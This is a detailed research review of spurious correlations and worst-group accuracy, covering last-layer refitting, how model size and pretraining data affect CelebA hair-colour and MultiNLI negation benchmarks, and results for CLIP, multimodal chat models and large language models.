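### Refitting on a small balanced set

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) developed refitting into a method called deep feature reweighting. They train a network with ERM, discard its final layer, and subsample held-out data so that all groups are the same size. They then fit a new final layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

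The held-out data come from the validation set. On CelebA, the set has 182 blond men, so each fit uses 728 images. On MultiNLI, the smallest group has 613 pairs, so each fit uses 3,678.

| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.9% | 95.3% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| ERM, final layer refitted | 88.3% | 91.3% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 92.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

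Refitting gained 41 points on CelebA and 9 on MultiNLI. ERM started closer to group DRO on MultiNLI, but refitting closed only about three quarters of the gap there, compared with nearly all of it on CelebA. After refitting, the worst group was seven points below the average on MultiNLI and three points below on CelebA. BERT's features may therefore be weaker for the rare groups in a way that no new final layer can fix.

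Class balance probably accounts for some of the difference, since only CelebA has uneven classes. A set with equal groups also has equal classes, so the new final layer is trained on data that are half blond instead of 15% blond, which makes it more likely to predict "blond" for anyone. On a test set of CelebA's size, the four-point fall in average accuracy means about 800 more mistakes overall, while about 75 more blond men are classified correctly. But class balance is unlikely to explain the whole gain on CelebA, since Gourabathina and colleagues gained only 12 points when they retrained the final layer on balanced classes.

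### Where the features come from

A refitted network's accuracy depends on pretraining and on 182 new images of blond men, as well as on what ERM learned on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues ran several controls, all with a ResNet-50, that help to separate these influences.

| Source of the features | CelebA worst-group accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining only | 73.1% |
| ERM on CelebA from a random start | 85.0% |
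| ImageNet pretraining, then ERM on CelebA | 88.3% |

When they skipped ERM on CelebA and fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on balanced validation images alone, it reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy. A few hundred balanced images were evidently enough to teach it much of the task. But the randomly initialised network could only have learned its features from CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 39.8% to 85.0% after refitting. Ordinary training on the imbalanced data had therefore taught it many of the features it needed to classify hair colour.

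When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all blond men from the training data, worst-group accuracy under ERM fell to 21.7%. It rose to 89.0% after they refitted the final layer on a balanced set that included the 1,387 blond men they had left out. Presumably the network had learned to recognise blond hair from the women.

Refitting the final layer worked less well on examples the network had already trained on. With the usual network, refitting on a balanced subset of the CelebA training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for a validation subset less than one-seventh the size. On MultiNLI, the training subset gave 71.5% and the validation subset gave 74.7%. The training examples probably worked less well because the network had memorised the rare ones, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples from the same group.

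The memorisation that Sagawa and colleagues blame for the failures of large models may affect the features as well as the final layer. If it does, a larger network might have worse features for refitting the final layer on the network's own training data. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this, because they used one size of network for each benchmark.

### The same features under different training methods

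If the final layer is mainly at fault, methods that improve worst-group accuracy should lose most of their advantage once every network gets a new final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the same refitting procedure. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after refitting.

| Training method | CelebA | MultiNLI |
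|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.0% → 89.4% | 67.5% → 72.6% |
| Class upsampling | 46.1% → 88.3% | 68.0% → 72.2% |
| Class upsampling, early stopping | 76.8% → 89.6% | |
| Group upsampling | 49.1% → 85.4% | 62.0% → 71.6% |
| Group upsampling, early stopping | 83.7% → 89.8% | |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.6% → 91.1% | 73.5% → 73.3% |

Refitting the final layer reduced the largest gap between methods from 47 points to less than 6 on CelebA, and from 12 to less than 2 on MultiNLI. Group DRO gained almost nothing from refitting, so its final layer was already close to the best one for its features.

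The collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw under class upsampling also appears here. On CelebA, long training scored 31 points lower than early stopping. Refitting the final layer reduced the gap to about one point, so the damage was almost entirely in that layer.

Regularisation had a similar effect. Without an L2 penalty, a ResNet-50 had the lowest worst-group accuracy on CelebA before refitting and the highest afterwards. In the early experiments on regularisation, a strong penalty may therefore have led the final layer to use what the network had learned about hair, rather than making the network learn more about it.

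### Features in larger models

Izmailov and colleagues then compared 78 ERM-trained models on CelebA, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXts of several sizes and with different pretraining. A ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy before refitting, at 51%. A much larger ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy (96.2% compared with 95.5%) but lower worst-group accuracy.

After refitting, the models with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy. A large ConvNeXt had the highest, at 92.2%. Higher average accuracy was therefore associated with better features, even when this was not apparent with the original final layer.

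Average accuracy usually rises with size, so the result suggests that larger models learn better features. But the best models also had a newer design and more pretraining data, which could also explain the result. The gain over the refitted ResNet-50, which reached 89.4%, is also small, at 2.8 points, or five blond men in the test set.

The MultiNLI comparison covered two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a later family of language models. The last column shows how accurately a refitted final layer predicted whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, again measured on the worst group.

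| Model | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, refitted | Detecting negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT Large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa Base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTa Large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

The larger model had better features in both families, by about 2.5 to 3 points. In BERT, this was less than the 4.5-point improvement under ERM, so part of that improvement apparently came from a better final layer. In DeBERTa, the features improved more than the ERM results did, so ERM results alone would have hidden most of the benefit of size. Negation was also harder to detect from the larger models' features, which would make it harder for the final layer to rely on negation.

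These are small differences between single models, and the Large versions are both wider and deeper than the Base versions. Switching from BERT to DeBERTa made a bigger difference than switching from Base to Large.

### Uneven features after balancing

Good features on the whole can still be less reliable for a rare group. LaBonte and colleagues looked for signs of this in networks they had fine-tuned with the best form of class balancing for each dataset. For each group, they measured how widely its features were spread around their average. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ of the group's covariance matrix gives the variance in the direction where the features vary most. Within each class y, they compared the smaller group with the larger one:

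$$\rho^{(y)} = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group in class } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group in class } y)}$$

For the blond class in CelebA, a ratio above 1 means the features of blond men are more spread out than those of blond women. More of the men can then fall on the wrong side of the boundary, even if the average blond man is on the right side. The ratio was at least 1 in every class of all four datasets, except in one training run for the non-blond class. LaBonte and colleagues call this difference in spread "spectral imbalance".

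The imbalance in spread between groups is a reason to doubt that the final layer is the whole problem, but its link to errors is uncertain. On CelebA, the class with the higher ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups in all three runs. On MultiNLI, this was true in only one of three runs. Small samples tend to give too high an estimate of the largest eigenvalue, so some of the imbalance may come from group size alone. The refitting results on CelebA also show that a new final layer can work well despite a larger spread.

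LaBonte and colleagues measured the imbalance in one size of network per dataset, a 15-million-parameter ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT Small for text. It is unknown whether the imbalance grows or shrinks in larger models.

### When there is too little balanced data

Refitting needs group labels and enough examples of the rare group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it where both are scarce. One of their two CelebA tasks is to recognise a smile, with an added watermark as the spurious attribute. The other is the usual hair colour and gender task, with only 800 training images and 200 for validation. In the version closest to the standard benchmark, eight of the training images show blond men.

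A ResNet-18 trained from a random start had a worst-group accuracy of 40.6%. Refitting its final layer on 32 of the training images, eight from each group, raised this only to 41.8%, or about two more correct classifications among the 165 blond men in the test set. In a second version, with two small groups, refitting lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

Poor features are probably not the full explanation, even though the network was trained on so few images. Another method in the same study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, also retrained only the final layer of the same network and reached 67.9%. It alters training images until the network changes its answer, and a second network then checks whether the hair colour really changed. If the colour did not change, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

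The features could therefore support much higher accuracy than the 32 images yielded. The comparison is uneven, because the second network had trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender also had to refit on images that the network had already fitted perfectly, which they acknowledge probably made refitting less effective.

### What this means for model size

This evidence suggests that larger pretrained models learn features that are no worse than those of smaller models, and sometimes better. Izmailov and colleagues found the larger models' features to be at least as good in their comparisons, and Menon and colleagues found that larger models could do better on the worst group after correction.

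The argument that larger models do worse holds up mainly as an explanation of what goes wrong in the final layer. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem and Waterbirds experiment both concern linear classifiers on ready-made features, so neither shows that a large network fails to learn the core feature. Their CelebA experiment trained whole networks, but its test errors do not show whether the learned features or the final layer was at fault.

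Class balance still affects whether the final layer uses good features. LaBonte and colleagues showed this by training only the final layer of pretrained ResNets of different sizes. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes made the trend with size much more favourable, even though the features were identical. On CelebA, balancing did not change the trend, which was also the case with full fine-tuning.

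However, deeper ResNets did worse on CelebA's blond men even after MARLA had corrected the final layer, possibly because their features for this group were worse. But MARLA's correction is restricted and uses no group labels, so the corrected layer may still have relied partly on gender. Refitting the final layers of the same networks on a group-balanced set would help distinguish these explanations.

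## Whether size or pretraining data does the work: vision-language models on CelebA

The large networks that did best in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison also had more pretraining data. Developers usually train larger models on more data, or on more carefully selected data, so a trend across released models can come from model size, the amount of data or how it was selected. Vision-language models, which link images to text, are useful for separating these effects because developers have published hundreds of them, in many sizes and with many different training sets.

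### Classifying hair colour without training on CelebA

The best-known vision-language model, OpenAI's CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length, so a picture can be compared with a sentence. In training, the model receives a batch of images with their captions from the web. The loss falls as each image's list moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) writes the loss as the average of two parts:

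$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{L_{\text{image-to-text}} + L_{\text{text-to-image}}}{2}$$

The first part measures how well the model matches images to captions, and the second how well it matches captions to images.

To classify hair colour, a researcher writes a prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The text encoder turns each prompt t_c into numbers, the image encoder does the same with the photograph x, and the predicted label is the one whose prompt is most similar to the photograph:

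$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here φ_I and φ_T are the two encoders, and sim is cosine similarity, which is high when two lists point in nearly the same direction. This use of a model is called zero-shot because the model gets no training on the task's own examples. If v is the list for the photograph and u the list for each prompt, all scaled to length 1, the model predicts "blond" when

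$$v \cdot (u_{\text{blond}} - u_{\text{other}}) > 0$$

This has the same form as the final layer of an ordinary classifier, except that the weights come from the prompts instead of from training on CelebA.

A zero-shot model isn't trained on CelebA's labels, so it can't memorise the blond men in the training set, and class balancing and upweighting don't apply. Its errors depend on the prompts and on what it learned from the web. Gender can still affect its predictions if captions that mention blond hair mostly accompany pictures of women. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, almost all earlier studies trace CLIP's social biases to stereotypes in its web data. A model may also classify different shades as blond than CelebA's annotators did, which lowers its accuracy even if gender doesn't affect its predictions.

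### The trend across 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos ran the largest test of this kind in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, published in July 2026. They evaluated 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their training data came from 24 datasets, ranging from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

They measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars, a benchmark with two spurious attributes. For each benchmark they computed Spearman's rank correlation between model size and accuracy, which is 1 if larger models are always more accurate, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if larger models are always less accurate.

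| Rank correlation with | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on CelebA's worst group, and so did models trained on more data. The correlation was slightly higher for data, but the difference almost disappeared when Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 different prompt templates (0.49 for parameters and 0.52 for data). Neither correlation isolates a cause, since the largest models tend to be trained on the most data.

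### Holding the data fixed

To isolate size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 series in which the models shared a family, training data, image resolution and patch size, and differed only in the size of the image encoder, a vision transformer. Pairing every model with every larger one in its series gives 26 comparisons. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.63 points on average. On CelebA's worst group, it was better in 10 and worse in 16, with an average change of −0.56 points. That is about one photograph if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set.

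The matched result can differ from the overall correlation, as it does in a series of four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, an open dataset of two billion image-text pairs from the web.

| Model, smallest to largest | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| H | 77.9% | 84.4% |
| g | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| bigG | 80.1% | 87.6% |

The six possible comparisons give changes of +1.1, −4.4, +4.3, −5.5, +3.2 and +8.7 points, an average of +1.2. Ranked from worst to best, the models' accuracies are second, third, first and fourth. With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

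$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

Suppose we add a fifth, smaller model trained on only 13 million pairs, with a worst-group accuracy of 44.4%, the average for models trained on a dataset of that size. The correlation rises to 0.7. A collection that includes small models trained on little data can thus show a strong correlation with size, even if size makes little difference once the data are fixed.

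The g model was the only one in any series that did worse on ImageNet than the next smaller model. The models were not matched on length of training, so its training run may have been weaker. Without the g model, worst-group accuracy in this series would rise with each increase in model size.

The 26 comparisons are not independent. For example, the g model's low score is used in three of them. Several of the 11 series also repeat the same family and dataset at a different image resolution, which leaves only six separate combinations of family and data. From the smallest to the largest model in each series, worst-group accuracy rises in three series and falls in eight, with an average change of −0.6 points. Tossing a coin 11 times would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

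Most of the average loss comes from one series, trained on the CommonCrawl-2.5B dataset, in which worst-group accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.9%. The average change across the 23 comparisons outside that series is −0.15 points. Sarridis and colleagues write that scaling hurts more often than it helps on CelebA, but their figures are equally consistent with scaling having no effect.

The models in these series were also all fairly capable, scoring between 78.9% and 87.6% on CelebA's worst group, so the results can't show whether increasing the size of a very small model would help.

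Image resolution follows the same pattern as size. Across all models, resolution has a correlation of 0.32 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but when only resolution changed, increasing it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.33 points on average.

### A benchmark with two misleading cues

UrbanCars consists of artificial images of a car and another object against a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Both the background and the other object can mislead the model, as when a pickup appears on a city street beside a traffic light. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object give eight groups.

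The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was only 0.05 here, compared with 0.19 for the 80 other templates. Size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both cues agreed with the label, but only 0.16 when both contradicted it. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context fits the label.

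In the matched series, increasing size lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.22 points on average, but accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. Individual changes ranged from −48 to +35 points, so the average is weak evidence that size hurts accuracy. The loss was concentrated in models trained on WebLI, a Google dataset of ten billion image-text pairs. Larger models did about 15 points worse on average in the five WebLI series and 1.5 points better in the other six. The effect of size on UrbanCars may therefore depend on the pretraining data or on the model families trained on it.

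### More data or better data

If size does not explain the overall correlation on CelebA, the training data might. Sarridis and colleagues report results for one type of CLIP model, the Base vision transformer, with six training sets and two patch sizes.

| Training data | Image-text pairs | Worst group, 16-pixel patches | Worst group, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 81.1% | 80.3% |
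| LAION-400M | 400 million | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| DataComp-1B | 1 billion | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI's original dataset | 400 million | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 69.4% | 76.4% |

Changing the pretraining data moved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points, while changing model size within a matched series moved it by at most 9 and usually much less. The amount of data does not account for the differences between datasets. The largest dataset gave the worst result in one column. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as much data of a similar kind, raised accuracy by 3.7 points with small patches and lowered it by 1.6 points with large ones.

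Collecting more web data can also make a dataset's content worse. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in one dataset's captions after the dataset grew from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs.

Careful curation of pretraining data might matter more than quantity. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* supports this mainly by comparing models trained on two datasets of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which a filtering network selected, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the paper treats as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different sets of models. On CelebA, the averages for the two datasets were almost equal, at 78.0% and 77.7%.

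Curated datasets did better in other comparisons on CelebA, though these comparisons have the same weakness. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B averaged 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. Several large DataComp models scored above 84%, but even the two DataComp Base models in the table beat the CommonPool average by about 20 points. Models trained on the filtered DFN-5B had the highest average of any dataset, 86.2%, but those trained on DFN-2B, a smaller dataset filtered in the same way, averaged only 73.3%.

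*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) independently supports the importance of data. It covers 131 models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, measures bias by how closely a model associates social groups with other concepts, and finds that pretraining data predicts this bias. This is indirect evidence about CelebA, because a model can have such associations without misclassifying many blond men.

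### How much depends on the prompt

Since the prompts act as the final layer, rewording them can change a model's accuracy without changing the model. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) and *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) all report zero-shot CelebA results for two of OpenAI's original CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and the much larger vision transformer ViT-L/14. Both models were trained on OpenAI's dataset of 400 million image-text pairs.

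| Zero-shot worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | 75.2% | 74.0% |

The smaller model did better each time, but its lead ranged from 1 to 28 points. Results for ViT-L/14 differed by 47 points between papers, far more than any effect of size in the matched series. The likely reason is that the papers worded their prompts differently. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* raised ViT-L/14's result from 27.0% to 66.9% by adding group descriptions to the prompts. Zhang and Ré tried several prompt templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so their figures depend on group labels even though they did not train the model on CelebA.

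The "not blond" class is particularly hard to describe in a prompt. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) includes prompts that describe the non-blond groups as having dark hair, which leaves out people with grey or red hair. Sarridis and colleagues used four descriptions of blond hair and eight for everyone else, including "auburn" and "bald". They used the same prompts for every model, so differences in wording cannot explain their trend, although a given wording may suit some models better than others.

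They also acknowledge that their results cover only zero-shot use and models from one public repository. The results don't include proprietary models or models with more than 3.6 billion parameters.

### Training a classifier on CLIP's features

Many developers also train a small classifier on CLIP's features, which exposes the model to CelebA's uneven groups again. Zhang and Ré measured the effect by freezing both encoders and training only a linear layer or an adapter on top of them. The adapter is a two-layer network that transforms the image features before they are compared with the prompts.

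| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA (average in brackets) | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0% (81.9%) | 62.1% (71.9%) |
| Linear layer, ERM | 11.9% (94.7%) | 28.3% (94.7%) |
| Adapter, ERM | 36.1% (94.2%) | 36.7% (94.2%) |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.0% (90.7%) | 84.6% (90.4%) |

Training a linear layer with ERM on ResNet-50's features raised average accuracy by 13 points, but the model then recognised only about 21 of the 180 blond men in the test set, although the same features had given 74.0% accuracy before the layer was trained. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of images therefore did not protect this model from the skew in CelebA once even one layer was trained on that dataset.

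The contrastive adapter reverses the damage without group labels in the training set. Zhang and Ré find images that the zero-shot model misclassifies and train the adapter to bring their features closer to those of correctly classified images with the same label. A simpler remedy, averaging the trained linear layer's weights with those from the prompts, reached 85.6% for ResNet-50 and 80.0% for ViT-L/14.

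*Project-Probe-Aggregate* lists 15 ways of using or training the two models on CelebA. ViT-L/14 had higher worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50 with ten of them, including ERM and all four that use group labels in training. ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy with the other five.

The paper's own method gave the best result for both models, and the gap between them was less than a point (91.1% for ResNet-50 and 90.4% for ViT-L/14). The method first removes from the image features the directions that match the class prompts, so that a classifier trained on what is left relies more on gender. It uses this classifier's mistakes to guess each training image's group, then trains a linear layer of only 4,096 parameters with a correction for group size. With a good enough final layer, the smaller model's features were evidently as useful for blond men as the larger model's.

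### Multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model combines an image encoder with a large language model, so a user can ask it about a photograph. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, whether the person in each CelebA image had blond hair.

| Qwen2-VL accuracy | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Not blond | 81.7% | 74.8% |

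Blond men, the worst group for nearly every model trained on CelebA, were now among the groups with the highest accuracy. The worst group was non-blond women, the largest group in the dataset. Weighted by the group sizes in the official test set, these figures imply an average accuracy of about 80%, compared with 95% for an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50. Qwen2-VL calls many more people blond than CelebA's annotators did, and it does so more often for women than for men, so gender may still influence its answers.

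Hosseini and colleagues conclude that CelebA is no longer a meaningful test for vision-language models. They looked at cases where the model and the label disagreed and found that the true hair colour was often unclear even to people.

The work above covered only one model size. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested 12 models on the same task, including two series of models in different sizes. They pooled the two groups in which gender suggests the wrong hair colour (blond men and non-blond women) and separately pooled the other two (blond women and non-blond men).

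| Model | Parameters | Accuracy where gender misleads | Accuracy where gender helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 82% | 92% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 89% | 91% |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 billion | 90% | 92% |

On CelebA, making the model about ten times larger barely helped InternVL2.5 and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by six points on images where gender is misleading. On Waterbirds, the same increases raised accuracy on images whose background suggested the wrong kind of bird, from 64% to 75% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 54% to 85% for InternVL2.5. Size had also helped ImageNet-pretrained ResNets on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

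The pooled figures are not worst-group accuracies. Non-blond women outnumber blond men by 54 to 1 in CelebA's test set, so if the sample kept those proportions, blond men had little effect on the result. The proprietary models tested were no better than the small open ones. Where gender misleads, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87%. Developers have since released much stronger models.

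The reasoning that the models wrote before answering did not help detect a reliance on gender. Many mentioned the person's gender, but almost none gave it as a reason for the answer.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which used a different CelebA attribute. They asked chat models whether the person in the photograph had wavy hair, and ran similar tests on six other datasets. They used three sizes each of LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama, from 4 to 109 billion parameters. Larger models treated different groups only slightly more evenly, and architecture and training usually made more difference than size.

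## Large language models and the negation cue in MultiNLI

Larger BERT and DeBERTa models did better on MultiNLI's worst group, but even DeBERTa Large has only 435 million parameters. Large language models, which generate text and can follow written instructions, are far bigger. The largest model in Meta's open Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, over 900 times as many as DeBERTa Large.

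Nobody appears to have published worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI's six groups for a large language model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gain continues at that scale. The available studies instead measure accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole, understanding of negation, or reliance on negation words as a sign of contradiction.

Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI depends on whether a model understands negation, whether it avoids using negation words as a cue for "contradiction", and how well it handles the task in general. Good results on one of these don't guarantee good results on another. A model can understand "never" perfectly well and still lean towards "contradiction" whenever it sees the word and is unsure. Ignoring "never" altogether would prevent the model from using it as a cue, but the model would then misread many sentences.

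### How the shortcut can enter

If a developer fine-tunes a large language model on MultiNLI, as with BERT, the model can learn the link between negation and contradiction from the crowd workers' sentences.

In zero-shot use, the developer only describes the task in a prompt, so any shortcut must come from earlier training. Negation may accompany disagreement in ordinary text, or the training data may include MultiNLI or similar datasets.

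The developer can also put a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, but the model can pick up a pattern from the examples. If the only example hypothesis containing "never" is labeled a contradiction, the model may treat the word as a sign of contradiction.

### Accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole

Larger language models do better on MultiNLI overall. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI's development data. They used the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

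All the models did poorly with no examples in the prompt. One example helped greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. With that many, the larger models in both families were more accurate. The three Llama models had trained on the same amount of text, so more pretraining text doesn't explain why the larger ones did better.

Madaan and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from scratch on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smaller model never rose above chance on MultiNLI, while the larger one improved steadily. The released 8-billion-parameter Llama does much better, so a small model apparently needs far more text to learn the task.

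They did not report results by group, so the gains may not extend to the rare groups.

### Fine-tuned models

The newest six-group figures come from small models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT Base and RoBERTa Base with ERM and measured worst-group accuracies of 62.1% and 71.3%. The worst group had only 87 pairs, so RoBERTa classified eight more pairs correctly than BERT. The two models are similar in size, and RoBERTa was pretrained on more text.

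Their main experiment tested reliance on surface patterns more directly. A language model proposed patterns that might give away the label, such as a negation word in the hypothesis, and wrote each one as a short program. Statistical tests kept ten patterns that went with a label in the data. GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. For a pattern tied to contradiction, the effect on the classifier is

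$$\Delta p = p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{original pair})$$

A clearly negative value means that the classifier was using the pattern. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The three that only BERT used were all associated with contradiction. A strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds of appearing with a contradiction were ten times as high as with other labels.

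The edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits on the effect of each pattern. Still, the comparison suggests that reliance on cues for contradiction can fall without a larger model.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) fine-tuned larger models on MultiNLI but tested them on HANS, where the misleading cue is word overlap. Going from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 Large, about twice the size, raised accuracy from 61.2% to 70.8%. Going from T5 Large to T5-3B, about four times the size, raised it only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

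Changing the training method helped T5 more than increasing the model's size. Korakakis and colleagues blended the internal features of typical examples with those of rare examples that had the same label, which brought T5 Large to 82.9%, four points above the larger T5-3B with ordinary training.

HANS results are a poor substitute for group accuracies on MultiNLI. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), fine-tuned models correctly classified 56.2% of HANS's non-entailed, high-overlap pairs, but 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI. HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on a shortcut.

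Little evidence exists on fine-tuning at larger scales, and it concerns other tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on instruction-following data with planted cues. In one setting, accuracy rose slightly with size under one training method (35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2%) and fell slightly under another (33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4%).

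Research on worst-group accuracy has mostly kept using BERT, which was still the text model in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI for models that learn from examples in their input. But it trained those models on MultiNLI for this purpose, so they are not general language models.

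### Adding a negation to every hypothesis

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct size comparison on the negation cue. Its set of tests, Shortcut Suite, starts from 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with equal numbers of the three labels. The negation test adds an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the end of every hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the correct label should stay the same, but a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction should make more mistakes.

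Another of their tests can serve as a rough control. It adds "red is red" or a similar phrase five times to one of the two sentences, which makes the text longer and stranger without adding a negation. The table gives zero-shot accuracy. Its last column is calculated from the first two, with A for accuracy and 1/3 as the accuracy of random guessing:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{negation}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - 1/3}$$

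| Model | Ordinary pairs | Negation added | Other filler added | Share of above-chance accuracy lost to negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42.1% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 50% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 54.3% | 54.6% | 55.4% | None |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 57.7% | 52.4% | 53.9% | 22% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62.2% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 37% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 74.5% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 36% |
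| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 60% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless the prompt asks them to reason first. The negation results give this only weak support. The larger Llama 3 model lost more points than the smaller one (14.8 compared with 10.6), but it was more accurate both before and after the negation was added, and both models lost about the same share of their above-chance accuracy. The Llama 2 models show no steady trend with size.

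The few-shot results support their conclusion most clearly. With three MultiNLI examples in the prompt, the added negation lowered the accuracy of the three Llama 2 models by 3.2, 8.8 and 12.6 points, from smallest to largest. The 70-billion-parameter model was less accurate on the altered pairs than the 13-billion-parameter model (45.2% versus 50.3%).

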